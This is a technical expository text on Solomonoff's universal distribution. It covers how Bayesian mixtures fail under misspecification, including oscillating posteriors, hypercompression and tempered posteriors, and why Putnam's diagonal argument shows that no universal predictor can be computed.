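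We could compare the mixture with a better component, which exploits the same regularity and also copies. But the odd bits may contain infinitely many increasingly complicated regularities. The mixture's savings could then outgrow those of any single component, and the limits would never rule out repeated errors on the even bits.

Lattimore and colleagues settled the question by another route. Their result concerns Solomonoff's normalized version of $M$, which rescales the two forecasts so that they add up to 1:

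$$M_{\text{norm}}(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Let $f$ be a program that always halts and, given the past bits, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If $f$ makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all are correct, then $M_{\text{norm}}$'s probability for the correct bit tends to 1 at the places where $f$ predicts, whatever the other bits are.

The proof looks at the programs whose output breaks the pattern. Take any such program and cut off its output at the first bit that contradicts $f$. The contradiction marks the end of the output, so the result behaves like a program that prints one finite sequence and halts. The probability that $M$ gives to a first violation after $x_{<n}$ is therefore, up to a constant factor, no more than 2 to the power of minus the complexity of the violating sequence. Correcting its last bit changes the complexity by at most a constant,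 so for some constant $c$

$$M_{\text{norm}}(\text{wrong bit}\mid x_{<n})\;\le\;c\,\frac{2^{-K(x_{1:n})}}{M(x_{1:n})}$$

The numerator essentially counts programs that print $x_{1:n}$ and then stop, while the denominator also counts those that continue. For a sequence of 0s, $M(x_{1:n})$ stays above a positive constant, because one short program prints 0s forever. A program that stops after exactly $n$ 0s must specify $n$, and for most $n$ the numerator is at most about $1/n$. Steffen Lempp and three other mathematicians had proved, in then-unpublished work, that the ratio tends to 0 along every infinite sequence, which completes the argument.

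The result fails without normalization. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the one before it, yet the probability $M$ assigns to the correct even-numbered bit does not tend to 1. $M$ assigns the rest to the possibility that the output stops.

The following construction shows how this can happen. A program containing a number $n$ starts from the empty sequence and runs the approximation of $M$ from below. Whenever the approximation gives one of the two continuations a probability above $2^{-n}$, the program appends the other bit and prints it. Each step discards at least $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the appending must end at some sequence $z$, whose continuations have a total probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. Because the program prints $z$, $M(z)$ is at least about $2^{-K(n)}$. For $n=100$ that is very roughly $2^{-13}$, while the continuations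 have at most $2^{-99}$ in total. $M$ therefore gives almost all its probability after $z$ to the output stopping. Lattimore and colleagues join such sequences together, with suitable choices of $n$, and double every bit. At infinitely many even places in the result, at least a fixed share of the probability goes to stopping.

This failure is mild if the task is only to name the next bit. $M$'s probability for the correct even bit stays above a positive constant, while its probability for the wrong one tends to 0. So from some point on, the more probable bit is always the correct one, with or without normalization.

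A more serious limitation is that the theorem gives no rate. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that the total error on the predictable bits might be at most a constant multiple of $K(f)$, as in Solomonoff's theorem, but they leave this open, along with the case in which a program gives only probabilities for the selected bits. The theorem therefore does not cover a classifier whose labels are right 95 per cent of the time, although such classifiers are much more common in practice than perfect ones.

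### A signal that answers the halting problem

Suppose the data include a signal that gives one bit for every program in a fixed order, 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever. Whether nature could contain such a signal is a separate question. No component can compute the whole signal, but many can use the part that has already arrived.

A lamp could light up when someone shows it a program that halts, and stay dark otherwise. A component can forecast the lamp by finding the program's number in the list and reading the corresponding bit of the signal. This forecast is a computable function of the data so far. If the component's code takes 500 bits, the mixture's total log loss is never more than 500 bits above that of a person who trusts the signal to forecast the lamp and forecasts everything else as the component does.

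The universal distribution loses surprisingly little on the signal itself. Consider the first $2^{20}$ answers, about a million, and let $m$ be the number of 1s among them. A program that contains $m$ can run all the listed programs in parallel until $m$ of them have halted. The others never will, so it can then print all the answers correctly. Writing down $m$ takes about 20 bits. The mixture's loss on the million answers is therefore at most about 20 bits plus the length of the fixed code and small terms, whereas coin-tossing would lose about a million bits. Doubling the list adds about one bit to this bound. The total loss still grows without limit, because no single component of the mixture predicts the whole signal correctly.

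No real forecaster could match this performance, because the program may have to run for longer than any computable function of the list's length, and nobody has a general way to find $m$ without the answers. But the performance implies that the million answers can save the universal distribution only about 20 bits on other data, plus the same small terms. If a second device repeated the answers, the universal distribution would predict them almost as well without having seen the first device. The signal would be very valuable to us because it would save computing time, which the universal distribution ignores.

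The signal could instead carry the same information in a form that is hard to predict, by emitting the binary digits of the halting probability. These digits are incompressible, so the mixture loses about a bit on each of them, and no computable forecaster does appreciably better in the long run. But the first 20 digits are enough to determine which programs of up to 20 bits halt. A procedure can run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that halt until the total agrees with the digits. Any program of up to 20 bits that halted after that would push the total too high, so the remaining programs of that length never halt. A component that contains this procedure can therefore use the digits to forecast the lamp for all programs of up to 20 bits, though it cannot forecast the next digit.

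Some harder questions cannot be answered even with the signal. Suppose a second lamp shows whether programs that can read the signal ever halt. Turing's original argument shows that no method of looking up answers in the signal can determine this for every such program. Counting the halting programs does not help either, because running one of them may require answers that the signal has not yet emitted.

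## How Bayesian prediction goes wrong when no hypothesis fits

The regret bound limits only the mixture's total log loss. When no hypothesis fits the source, the mixture can stay within that limit and still predict the wrong bit every time, switch forever between opposite conclusions, or give more weight to many bad hypotheses than to one that is nearly right.

### A sequence built against the predictor

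On Ryabko's worst-case sequence, where each bit has the value to which the predictor gave the lower probability, the log loss after $n$ bits is at least $n$. Let the predictor be $M$, and if it makes the two values equally probable, let the sequence take the one that the forecaster would not have named. The loss can't be much more than $n$, because the uniform measure is one of $M$'s components. If that component has a weight of $2^{-20}$, for example, dominance gives

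$$n\;\le\;-\log_2 M(x_{1:n})\;\le\;n+20$$

Even on this sequence, $M$ loses at most 20 bits more than coin-tossing. Its forecasts converge to 1/2, because it loses at least 1 bit at every step and the excess over 1 bit per step can total at most 20 bits over all steps. A forecast that gives the actual bit a probability of 0.4 loses 1.32 bits, so forecasts that bad or worse can occur at most 62 times.

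A forecaster who always names the bit that $M$ considers more probable is wrong at every step, though by smaller and smaller margins. Always naming 0, or always naming 1, would be wrong only about half the time in the long run, because half the sequence's bits are 1s in the limit. This follows from Levin's criterion for a random sequence of the fair coin, which the sequence meets because $M$ gives its first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The scores over 10,000 bits are as follows.

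| Forecaster | Total log loss | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Uses $M$ and names the more probable bit | 10,000 to 10,020 | 10,000 |
| Uses $M$ and guesses at random with its probabilities | 10,000 to 10,020 | 5,000 to 5,007 on average |
| Gives each bit 1/2 and guesses by tossing a coin | 10,000 | 5,000 on average |
| Always names the same bit | Infinite, if stated as a certainty | About 5,000 |
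| Sees $M$'s forecast before each bit | 0 | 0 |

The last forecaster knows how the sequence works and predicts the bit that $M$ makes less probable. No program can do this, because no program can compute $M$'s forecasts. Every program does badly here. By the regret bound, a component $\nu$ must lose at least $n-K(\nu)$ bits on the first $n$, so a 1,000-bit program loses at least 9,000 bits on the first 10,000. But $M$'s regret relative to the better-informed forecaster grows by at least one bit per step.

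A source that defeats $M$ in this way needs access to uncomputable forecasts, so it is hard to take seriously as a physical possibility. A predictor that runs on a computer is much easier to defeat, because an opponent needs only a copy of the program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the resulting sequence to argue against computable universal predictors.

### A posterior that never settles

The next failure needs no adversary. Return to the observer who starts with equal weights on hypotheses A and B, under which a coin lands 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3, and suppose that the coin is in fact fair. Each 1 doubles the odds of A against B, and each 0 halves them. After $h$ 1s and $t$ 0s,

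$$\log_2\frac{w(A\mid x)}{w(B\mid x)}=h-t$$

With a fair coin, these log odds follow a random walk that moves up or down by one bit at each toss. The walk reaches every level, positive and negative, infinitely often with probability 1, and its typical distance from zero grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. A distance of 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1. After a million tosses, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that one of the hypotheses has a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. By then the observer has switched from 99.9 per cent confidence in one hypothesis to the same confidence in the other about 40 times on average, and these reversals continue indefinitely.

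While nearly certain of either hypothesis, the observer has an expected log loss per toss of

$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32+\tfrac12\log_2 3\;\approx\;1.085$$

This is 0.085 bits more than the loss from forecasting 1/2. Over a million tosses, the extra loss comes to about 84,600 bits. The regret bound still holds, since the mixture's total loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the better hypothesis, but both hypotheses forecast poorly. Learning makes the forecasts worse in this example, because an observer who ignored the data and left the weights equal would forecast 1/2, the true probability, every time.

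*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of the difficulties of reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner, lists endless oscillation first among the things that can go wrong without realizability. It adds that probabilities may not be calibrated, that estimates of statistics such as the mean may be arbitrarily bad, and that attempts to infer hidden variables or causal structure may fail. The coin example also shows poor calibration, because when the observer gives a 1 a probability of about 2/3, the coin lands 1 only about half the time. Demski and Garrabrant accept that the loss bound still holds despite these failures.

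A mixture over all programs would handle this coin easily because it includes the fair-coin hypothesis, whose lead over A and B grows by 0.085 bits per toss on average. The universal mixture would oscillate only if two programs kept overtaking each other on data that no third program predicted better than both.

Third programs that make this difficult are easy to write. One averages the two rivals' forecasts at every step. For the two coins, it forecasts 1/2 and is $0.085\,n$ bits ahead of both whenever they are level. Others follow B up to some step $n$ and A from then on. Specifying that step takes about $\log_2 n$ bits plus smaller terms. If B's lead at step $n$ were much larger than that, such a program would have more weight than A from then on, and A's posterior probability could never again come close to 1.

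So if two programs take turns leading forever in the universal mixture, the gap between them at step $n$ can't be much more than $\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant. For a million tosses $\log_2 n$ is about 20, while the random walk is typically hundreds of bits from zero. The averaging program also gains on both programs whenever they disagree, so their forecasts can differ appreciably on only a vanishing share of the steps, and the oscillation would hardly affect the predictions. But the mixtures people run in practice contain a limited list of models, often with no such compromise programs among them, and there the swings can be as wide as in the coin example.

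### Confidence in the least bad hypothesis

Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior weight ends up within a set called the *asymptotic carrier*. If the model is correct, this set contains only the true parameter value. If the model is wrong, the set may contain several values, and the posterior need not converge to a fixed division of the weight among them.

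For independent observations, the set normally consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that the posterior concentrates around such hypotheses for much larger models, under conditions on the size of the model and the prior weight near the best hypotheses. In the example above, A and B are equally far from the fair coin, so both belong to the set and the posterior keeps shifting between them.

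An exact tie is unusual. If the coin lands 1 with probability 0.51, A is slightly closer to the truth than B, and the log odds in favor of A rise by an average of 0.02 bits per toss. After 100,000 tosses A leads by about 2,000 bits, and the observer is practically certain that the bias is 2/3. The posterior compares hypotheses only with one another, so it can overwhelmingly favor a hypothesis that is only slightly less wrong than the rest.

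When competing models are about equally wrong, the posterior tends to support one strongly and reject the others. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, use this to explain why Bayesian methods for reconstructing species' evolutionary trees often give spuriously high probabilities to particular trees.

The closest hypothesis in KL divergence may also be the wrong one for the task. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that log loss grows without limit as the probability given to an outcome approaches zero, which makes the posterior sensitive to outliers. If a hypothesis gives an event a probability of one in a billion and the event happens once, the hypothesis loses about 30 bits. That loss can outweigh a long record of slightly better forecasts of other events.

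Even when the closest hypothesis is useful, the posterior can be too narrow or too wide. Jewson explains that under misspecification its width generally no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. In the earlier weather example, one day in ten is wet but wet days tend to follow each other. An observer who treats the days as tosses of a coin with unknown bias will estimate the frequency of rain correctly in the long run. But because the days are dependent, the observed frequency varies about 1.22 times as much as the coin model implies, so an interval that should contain the true frequency 95 per cent of the time contains it only about 89 per cent of the time. More data will narrow the interval but won't bring its coverage up to 95 per cent.

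### Good forecasts from bad hypotheses

A posterior can also put nearly all its weight on hypotheses that are far from the one closest to the truth, while the mixture's cumulative log loss remains excellent. Suppose that a fair coin produces the data and that half the prior weight is on a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.55. The other half is divided equally among hypotheses that each correspond to a different table of 20,000 bits, with every possible table included. Each hypothesis gives every bit in its table a 90 per cent chance of matching the data.

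The past tosses carry no information about the next entry in a table, so the tables' forecasts always average to 1/2. As a group, the tables lose exactly 1 bit per toss, compared with about 1.007 for the slightly biased coin. After 10,000 tosses, their total loss is about 70 bits lower than the coin's, and together they have practically all the weight. The mixture has lost at most 10,001 bits, so its log loss shows no problem.

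But each table predicts the next toss very badly. It assigns 90 per cent probability to a prediction that is right half the time, so its expected loss is 1.74 bits. The posterior has shifted from a nearly correct hypothesis to an enormous number of bad ones, whose errors cancel when their predictions are averaged. No single table ever has as much weight as the coin, but there are so many tables that together they outweigh it.

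*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) reports the same pattern in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. Linear regression predicts a quantity $Y$ as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. The standard model assumes the noise has the same variance whatever the inputs are. In the main experiment, an observer averages over models that use from 0 to 50 inputs, with widely used priors on the weights and the noise.

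The experiment compares two sources of data. In both, the true weights are 0.1 for the first four inputs and 0 for the rest. In the first, the noise variance is always 1/40, as the model assumes. In the second, a fair coin decides whether each data point is ordinary, with a noise variance of 1/20, or has all its inputs and $Y$ equal to exactly 0. The average noise variance is again 1/40, and the best hypothesis still has the right four weights. The extra points lie exactly where the true formula puts them, so one would expect them to be harmless or even helpful.

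The standard posterior performed very well on the first source. On the second, it favoured models with far too many inputs, predicted $Y$ badly by squared error, and implied that its predictions were much more accurate than they were. These results were averages over 30 runs. The posterior eventually recovered, but took much longer when the observer allowed up to 100 inputs instead of 50. Allowing more inputs made no noticeable difference when the model was correct.

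The mixture again forecasts well by log loss because its components make different predictions. The complicated models make similar predictions at the zero point and different ones elsewhere, so their averaged distribution is narrow at the zero point and wide elsewhere. This matches the real pattern of noise better than any single model with constant noise can. The average has such a low loss on the easy points that its total log loss is lower than that of the best single hypothesis, which Grünwald and van Ommen call *hypercompression*. But the formula that comes from averaging the models still predicts $Y$ poorly.

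Hypercompression is a sign that something is wrong with the model. If a hypothesis is true, the probability that the mixture's total log loss ever falls $k$ bits below that hypothesis's is at most $2^{-k}$. In one run, the mixture was so far ahead of the best hypothesis after about 90 data points that the probability of such a lead under a correct model would have been below $e^{-30}$, about one in ten trillion.

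Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that their experiments with finite samples can't prove that the posterior would fail forever with unlimited inputs. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved such a failure for a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen also describe their source as "evilly chosen", but they cite a preliminary study by Rianne de Heide that found the same overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and in air pollution data from London.

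The universal mixture can't outperform all its own components, because it is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure and so belongs to the class it averages over. The danger is in smaller classes that leave out averages of their members, and most models that statisticians use are classes of this kind.

### Tempering the likelihood

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to learn more slowly from the data. In a *tempered* posterior, the observer raises the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

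$$w_\eta(\nu\mid x)\;\propto\;w(\nu)\,\nu(x)^{\eta}$$

Setting $\eta=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and setting $\eta=0$ keeps the weights fixed. The update is the same as in Vovk's aggregating algorithm with log loss, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

In the example with the tables, setting $\eta=1/2$ is enough to reverse the result. Each toss multiplies the total unnormalised weight of the tables by $\tfrac12(\sqrt{0.9}+\sqrt{0.1})\approx 0.632$, a loss of 0.661 bits. The biased coin's weight falls by only half of 1.007 bits, or 0.504 bits. After 10,000 tosses the coin leads by about 1,570 bits. Taking the square root before averaging reduces the benefit of errors that cancel, so the tables as a group are rewarded less for a forecast that no single table makes.

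The mixture's log loss can't be relied on to choose $\eta$, because hypercompression makes $\eta=1$ look good by that standard. Grünwald and van Ommen instead use an algorithm called SafeBayes, which tries a range of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log loss from forecasting each next point with a single hypothesis drawn from the tempered posterior. It then selects the $\eta$ with the lowest total. In the table example, the ordinary posterior loses 1.74 bits per toss by this measure once the tables dominate, and the tempered one loses about 1.007.

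In the regression experiments, two versions of SafeBayes did nearly as well as the ordinary posterior when the model was correct, and far better when it was wrong. The longer preliminary version, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), adds that the ordinary posterior is fine if only log loss matters. Tempering is useful for other goals, such as low squared error or a reliable estimate of one's own accuracy.

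Lowering the learning rate $\eta$ also raises the limit on regret relative to $\nu$ to $K(\nu)/\eta$ bits under the universal weights, so $\eta=1/2$ doubles it. With two coins and $\eta=1/2$, the random walk moves in steps of half a bit instead of one, but the posterior still alternates forever between near-certainty in one coin and near-certainty in the other. The *Supplementary material* to the 2017 paper confirms that SafeBayes can't handle every kind of misspecification. According to Jewson, a single learning rate also can't generally correct the posterior's width for all parameters at once. He describes a broader family of methods that replace log loss in the update with a loss suited to the task, though the observer then has to decide how heavily to weigh that loss against the prior.

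### Decisions that rest on the posterior

How much these failures matter depends on how someone acts on the forecasts. Suppose a gambler bets at even odds on the sequence built against $M$. If she divides her whole capital between 0 and 1 in proportion to $M$'s probabilities, she always keeps at least $2^{-20}$ of it, about a millionth. If she bets one dollar on the more probable bit every time, she loses a dollar at every step. She can limit her losses by betting only when $M$ gives one of the bits a probability of 0.4 or less, since this happens at most 62 times.

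That precaution doesn't help the observer with the two coins, because his forecasts do not approach 1/2. Suppose he can repeatedly bet on the next toss, winning 60 cents if he is right and losing a dollar if he is wrong. When he is nearly certain of A, he expects to gain about 7 cents per toss by betting on 1. He actually loses an average of 20 cents, and he will keep accepting such bets as long as someone offers them.

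Decisions that depend on which hypothesis is true are even more vulnerable. If A and B called for different repairs to a machine, the observer would change his mind about the repair about 40 times in a million tosses, each time with 99.9 per cent confidence. In the table example, the mixture's forecasts correctly treat the next toss as even, but someone who drew one hypothesis from the posterior and acted on it would almost certainly be 90 per cent confident about the next toss for no reason.

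Choosing actions by drawing a hypothesis in this way is a standard method called Thompson sampling. Demski and Garrabrant discuss it in connection with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that chooses its actions using the universal distribution. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One is that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if the environment is a sample from the universal distribution, which is true almost by definition. Another is that a version using Thompson sampling eventually acts optimally in any environment that a program with access to random bits can simulate. Nobody knows how well AIXI would do in other environments.

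The bound on prediction can't fill this gap, because it covers only the data that the agent's own actions produce. An agent that never opens a door can perfectly predict everything it observes, even if all its hypotheses about the room behind the door are wrong.

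## Why a universal predictor cannot be computed

No program can run the predictor that has all these guarantees. Every predictor that a program can run fails on some sequence that another program can print, so a better definition would not help. Putnam published this argument in 1963, in a volume on Carnap's philosophy, as an objection to Carnap's search for a formula that measures how strongly evidence supports a prediction. The objection affects both reasons for averaging over programs. A forecaster who assumes that the source is computable wants a predictor that learns every computable source, but no computable predictor does. A forecaster who wants to do about as well as any usable method cannot use the mixture of all usable methods, because that mixture is not itself usable.

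### Putnam's argument

For any computable predictor $p$, a program can generate a modified version of Ryabko's worst-case sequence against $p$. The program may only be able to approximate $p$'s probabilities, so it cannot always determine whether one is exactly 1/2. It therefore computes $p$'s probability that the next bit is 1 to within 0.01, and makes that bit 1 if the computed value is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most 0.51, so it loses at least 0.97 bits at every step.

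A program can print the sequence by running $p$ and outputting the opposite of its prediction. Suppose that $p$'s program has 1,000 bits and the extra code takes 100. The universal distribution then loses at most about 1,100 bits on the whole infinite sequence, while $p$ loses more than 9,700 on the first 10,000 bits. So $p$ never learns a source that is deterministic and fairly simple, and its regret relative to another computable predictor grows without limit.

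The bad sequence can be as ordinary as 010101..., which the recipe produces against Laplace's rule when the arithmetic is exact. The rule loses about 10,006 bits on the first 10,000 steps. Averaging the rule with a predictor that assigns this sequence probability 1 limits the loss to 1 bit, but the average is also computable, so it has a bad sequence of its own. The same is true of every later repair made this way.

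Sterkenburg recounts that Carnap responded by giving up the requirement that a method learn every computable pattern. Putnam had given the example of a law that makes the prime-numbered positions red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. This restriction is sensible, but it is a stronger assumption about the source than computability.

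Putnam thought that his argument did not apply to scientists. In his account, they use the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data so far. This method eventually settles on any true computable hypothesis, if somebody proposes it. Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour objected in 1994 that the method's success depends on the proposals. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a sufficiently rich stream of proposals would have to be uncomputable. Sterkenburg adds that a Bayesian who received the same proposals could do equally well. He concludes that Putnam's argument leaves two dubious-sounding options: either there are computable patterns that science cannot find, or science is itself uncomputable.

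### Why the universal distribution uses semimeasures

Putnam's argument also shows why no program can list exactly the computable measures. If one could, another program could compute their mixture to any precision by giving the $n$th measure a weight such as $1/(n(n+1))$ and adding up enough terms. This mixture would dominate every computable measure, including the one that gives probability 1 to the mixture's bad sequence. Its loss on that sequence would then be both bounded and unbounded, which is a contradiction.

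The theory of computable functions has the same problem and a well-known way around it. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$ that are defined for every input. The function whose value at $n$ is $f_n(n)+1$ would then be computable and defined for every input, but missing from the list. If we also admit programs that run forever on some inputs, we can list all programs, and the contradiction disappears because $f_n(n)$ may have no value.

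Levin did something similar for probabilities. He listed all the programs that print lower bounds on the probabilities of finite sequences. Some of them print bounds that no semimeasure can satisfy, such as 0.6 for the sequence 0 and 0.7 for the sequence 1. He corrected these programs by accepting a new bound only if some semimeasure could satisfy both it and all the bounds accepted so far. This correction doesn't affect programs whose bounds were already consistent, and it makes every other program approximate some semimeasure. The corrected list therefore contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure and nothing else.

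This correction would not work for measures. A program may stop raising its bounds before they add up to 1, and in general nobody can tell whether it will raise them further, so the list has to allow probabilities that add up to less than 1.

The weighted sum of the components' lower bounds gives lower bounds for the mixture, so the mixture belongs to the class it averages over. Putnam's recipe no longer produces a contradiction, because it requires finding a bit with a low probability, and a lower bound cannot show that a probability is low. For a measure, the probabilities of the two continuations have a known total, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other. This inference can fail for a semimeasure because some of that total may be missing. Levin gave the existence of universal elements as one reason for introducing semicomputable measures, and Sterkenburg considers it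 the main one.

### The forecasts are ratios

A forecaster needs the probability of the next bit given the data, $M(x1)/M(x)$. During the approximation, the lower bounds on $M(x1)$ and $M(x)$ can only rise, but their ratio can move either way, so the forecaster never knows whether the current forecast is too high or too low. Suppose the bounds are 0.01 for $M(x1)$ and 0.02 for $M(x)$, which gives a forecast of 1/2. If the bound on $M(x)$ rises to 0.04, the forecast drops to 1/4, and if the bound on $M(x1)$ then rises to 0.03, the forecast jumps to 3/4.

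Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no procedure can approximate all the forecasts from below. Their proof uses Lattimore and colleagues' sequence of copied bits, on which $M$'s probability for the copy at the even places falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. Suppose $M$'s forecasts were lower semicomputable. Then a rival that uses the same forecasts for the odd-numbered bits and gives every copy probability 1 would be lower semicomputable too. $M$ would dominate this rival, which would bound $M$'s regret relative to it. But the two forecasts are the same at the odd places, and $M$ falls behind by at least a fixed amount at infinitely many even places, so its regret is unbounded, which is a contradiction.

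Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that needs no special sequence. Suppose that a program could approximate $M$'s forecasts from below. If we keep adding 1s to any finite data, $M$'s forecast for another 1 eventually exceeds 1/2, because the data followed by endless 1s is a computable sequence. The program could find a long enough run of 1s by checking runs of every length in parallel, so that it doesn't get stuck on one, until a lower bound exceeds 1/2. Adding that many 1s and then a 0, and repeating this forever, produces a computable sequence. $M$ gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, and so loses more than 1 bit each time. If the sequence has a weight of $2^{-300}$ in the mixture, then by the 300th 0 $M$ has lost more than the 300 bits that dominance allows, so no such program can exist.

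This is essentially Putnam's original argument. He required only that, after any data, one could compute some number of further 1s that would be enough to raise the forecast for a 1 above 1/2. The predictor itself did not have to be computable, so his proof already covered predictors whose forecasts a program can approximate from below.

$M$'s forecasts are still *limit computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right value, with no guarantee that each guess is better than the last. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the correct one if the program ran long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. They treat limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal method, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything that lacks it.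 Solomonoff's normalized version of $M$ is also limit computable. Leaving out all programs whose output stops also removes the missing probability, but for some universal machines the result is not even limit computable.

Widening the pool of rivals to all limit-computable predictors does not yield one that is optimal among them, because Putnam's argument applies again one level up. For any predictor in the pool, a machine with a halting oracle can compute the limits of the guesses and use them to construct a sequence on which that predictor does badly. That sequence is limit computable, so some rival in the pool predicts it perfectly. The same happens with stronger oracles. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) concludes that Solomonoff and Levin's strategy does not escape Putnam's argument.

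### Why not mix the computable measures?

A defender could say that the universal distribution is the best available compromise, since it learns every computable source and is almost computable. Sterkenburg replies in his 2026 chapter that one could equally call it unsatisfying on both counts. It is not computable, and it is optimal over the class of predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures, which hardly looks like a natural description of the methods available to us.

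He points out that a forecaster using such a predictor cannot wait forever for the approximation to settle, and so has to stop at some point and use the current value. If a program decides when to stop, the forecaster is using a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If the decision is uncomputable, we could never have carried out the method.

If we no longer require a computable predictor, we can also choose a simpler one. Sterkenburg asks why we should not just average over all computable measures. This mixture also learns every computable source. Its probabilities sum to one, and it fits the more natural assumption that a computable measure generates the data.

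The simpler mixture need not be harder to approximate, either. It can include every program that might compute forecasts, using each program's forecasts until it first fails to deliver one and forecasting 1/2 from then on. Every program then yields a computable measure, and every computable measure appears at least once. A machine with a halting oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts because it can determine when a program will fail, so these forecasts are limit computable, just like $M$'s. The universal distribution keeps one advantage, since a program can approximate $M(x)$ itself from below and so establish ever better upper limits on $M$'s total log loss. This is useful in the theory but does not help to forecast the next bit.

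### An ideal to approximate

Solomonoff accepted that the universal distribution is uncomputable and suggested in 1997 that it could serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods. The usual way to approximate it is to run each candidate program for a limited number of steps and ignore any output that has not appeared by then. Raising the limits brings the approximation closer to the universal distribution. Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, in which philosophers look for standards of rationality that people can approach but never fully meet.

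He has two main objections. First, every computable method approximates some universal distribution, because one can design a universal machine that, within given limits on program length and running time, runs only that method. We therefore learn nothing about a method's quality by calling it an approximation. Second, the universal distribution has its status because it learns every computable source, which no computable approximation does. The theory also gives us no way to tell which of two approximations will do better on the data we are likely to see. In his view, the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and thinking hard about the assumptions built into one's method would be more helpful.

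*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that the appeal to approximation also undermines the usual defence of the choice of universal machine, which is that the choice hardly matters because different universal distributions agree in the long run. Each universal distribution is a component of every other, so by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, a forecaster who uses one is certain that their forecasts will merge with those of any other. But computable approximations need not agree in the long run. By Putnam's argument, each computable measure gives probability 0 to a sequence constructed to defeat it, and another computable measure may give that sequence a positive probability.

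For example, let forecaster A give equal weight to "all 0s" and to the uniform measure, while forecaster B uses only the uniform measure. If the data consist entirely of 0s, A soon expects another 0 with near certainty (0.9995 after ten of them), but B's probability stays at 1/2. A's probability that a 1 will ever appear approaches 0, while B's remains 1, so their disagreement on this question becomes as large as possible. A initially gives this outcome probability 1/2. B is certain that a 1 will appear, after which the two forecasts would be identical. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one forecaster gives positive probability to something another has ruled out, the first must also give positive probability to their views moving as far apart as possible.

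Approximations can differ in this way simply because they use different universal machines. Translating a program from one machine to another adds to its length and running time, so a program can fit within the limits on one machine and exceed them on the other. The mixture for the second machine then excludes that program, no matter how much data arrives.

One could accept only approximations that rule out the same events as each other. Neth answers that these would all rule out some of the same computable sequences, so accepting only them would mean assuming more about the world than that it is computable. A referee suggested instead that the forecaster's real probabilities are those of the universal distribution, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that a person or a machine could have uncomputable probabilities, because it is plausible that any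 physical agent can represent and act on only computable ones.

The dilemma is a good reply to anyone who says that more data will make the choice of machine irrelevant for real forecasters. It matters less to someone who cares about regret, because A and B could both switch to the average of their two predictors, which is computable and never falls more than 1 bit behind either one. They can settle any particular disagreement this way, but the average will always leave out other computable predictors.

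### What a time-bounded mixture guarantees, and what it costs

Suppose a forecaster runs every program of up to $L$ bits, allows each one $T$ steps per forecast, and substitutes 1/2 for any forecast that does not arrive in time. Each program then defines a computable measure, and their mixture is also a computable measure. If the programs, of which there are about $2^{L+1}$, have equal weight, the mixture's total log loss on any sequence is at most $L+1$ bits more than any single program's. If one of the programs gives the true probabilities, Solomonoff's convergence theorem also applies, with $L+1$ in place of $K(\mu)$.

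This gives the advice to include many hypotheses somewhat more content than Sterkenburg allows, because it limits how much each addition can increase regret. Doubling the number of equally weighted methods raises the limit on regret by only 1 bit, but it also doubles the running time, which is about $2^{L+1}\,T$ steps per forecast. The following figures are for a limit of a million steps per program and a computer that performs a trillion steps per second.

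| Longest program included | Limit on regret to any program included | Time for one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 21 bits | 2 seconds |
| 40 bits | 41 bits | 25 days |
| 60 bits | 61 bits | 73,000 years |
| 100 bits | 101 bits | $8\times10^{16}$ years |

There are far too many 100-bit programs to run them all, even though earlier examples used programs of that length to represent simple sources. The forecaster could start with short programs and add longer ones as the data come in. If programs of length $L$ join at bit $2^L$, only about $2n$ programs are running at bit $n$. But a 40-bit program then joins only after about a trillion bits, and until then the mixture can do worse than that program by up to a bit per step. Practical methods instead use hypotheses that are easy to average together, as Laplace's rule does for coins, and leave out nearly all others.

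Putnam's argument also applies to the time-bounded mixture. For $L=1{,}000$, the program that prints the mixture's bad sequence could well be short enough to be included, since it needs only the two limits and some fixed code. If it is, it must exceed the time limit, and it does, because it has to run the entire mixture before printing each bit. This makes it easier to accept that we will always miss some computable patterns, since a pattern of this kind takes more computing than any method in the mixture may use.

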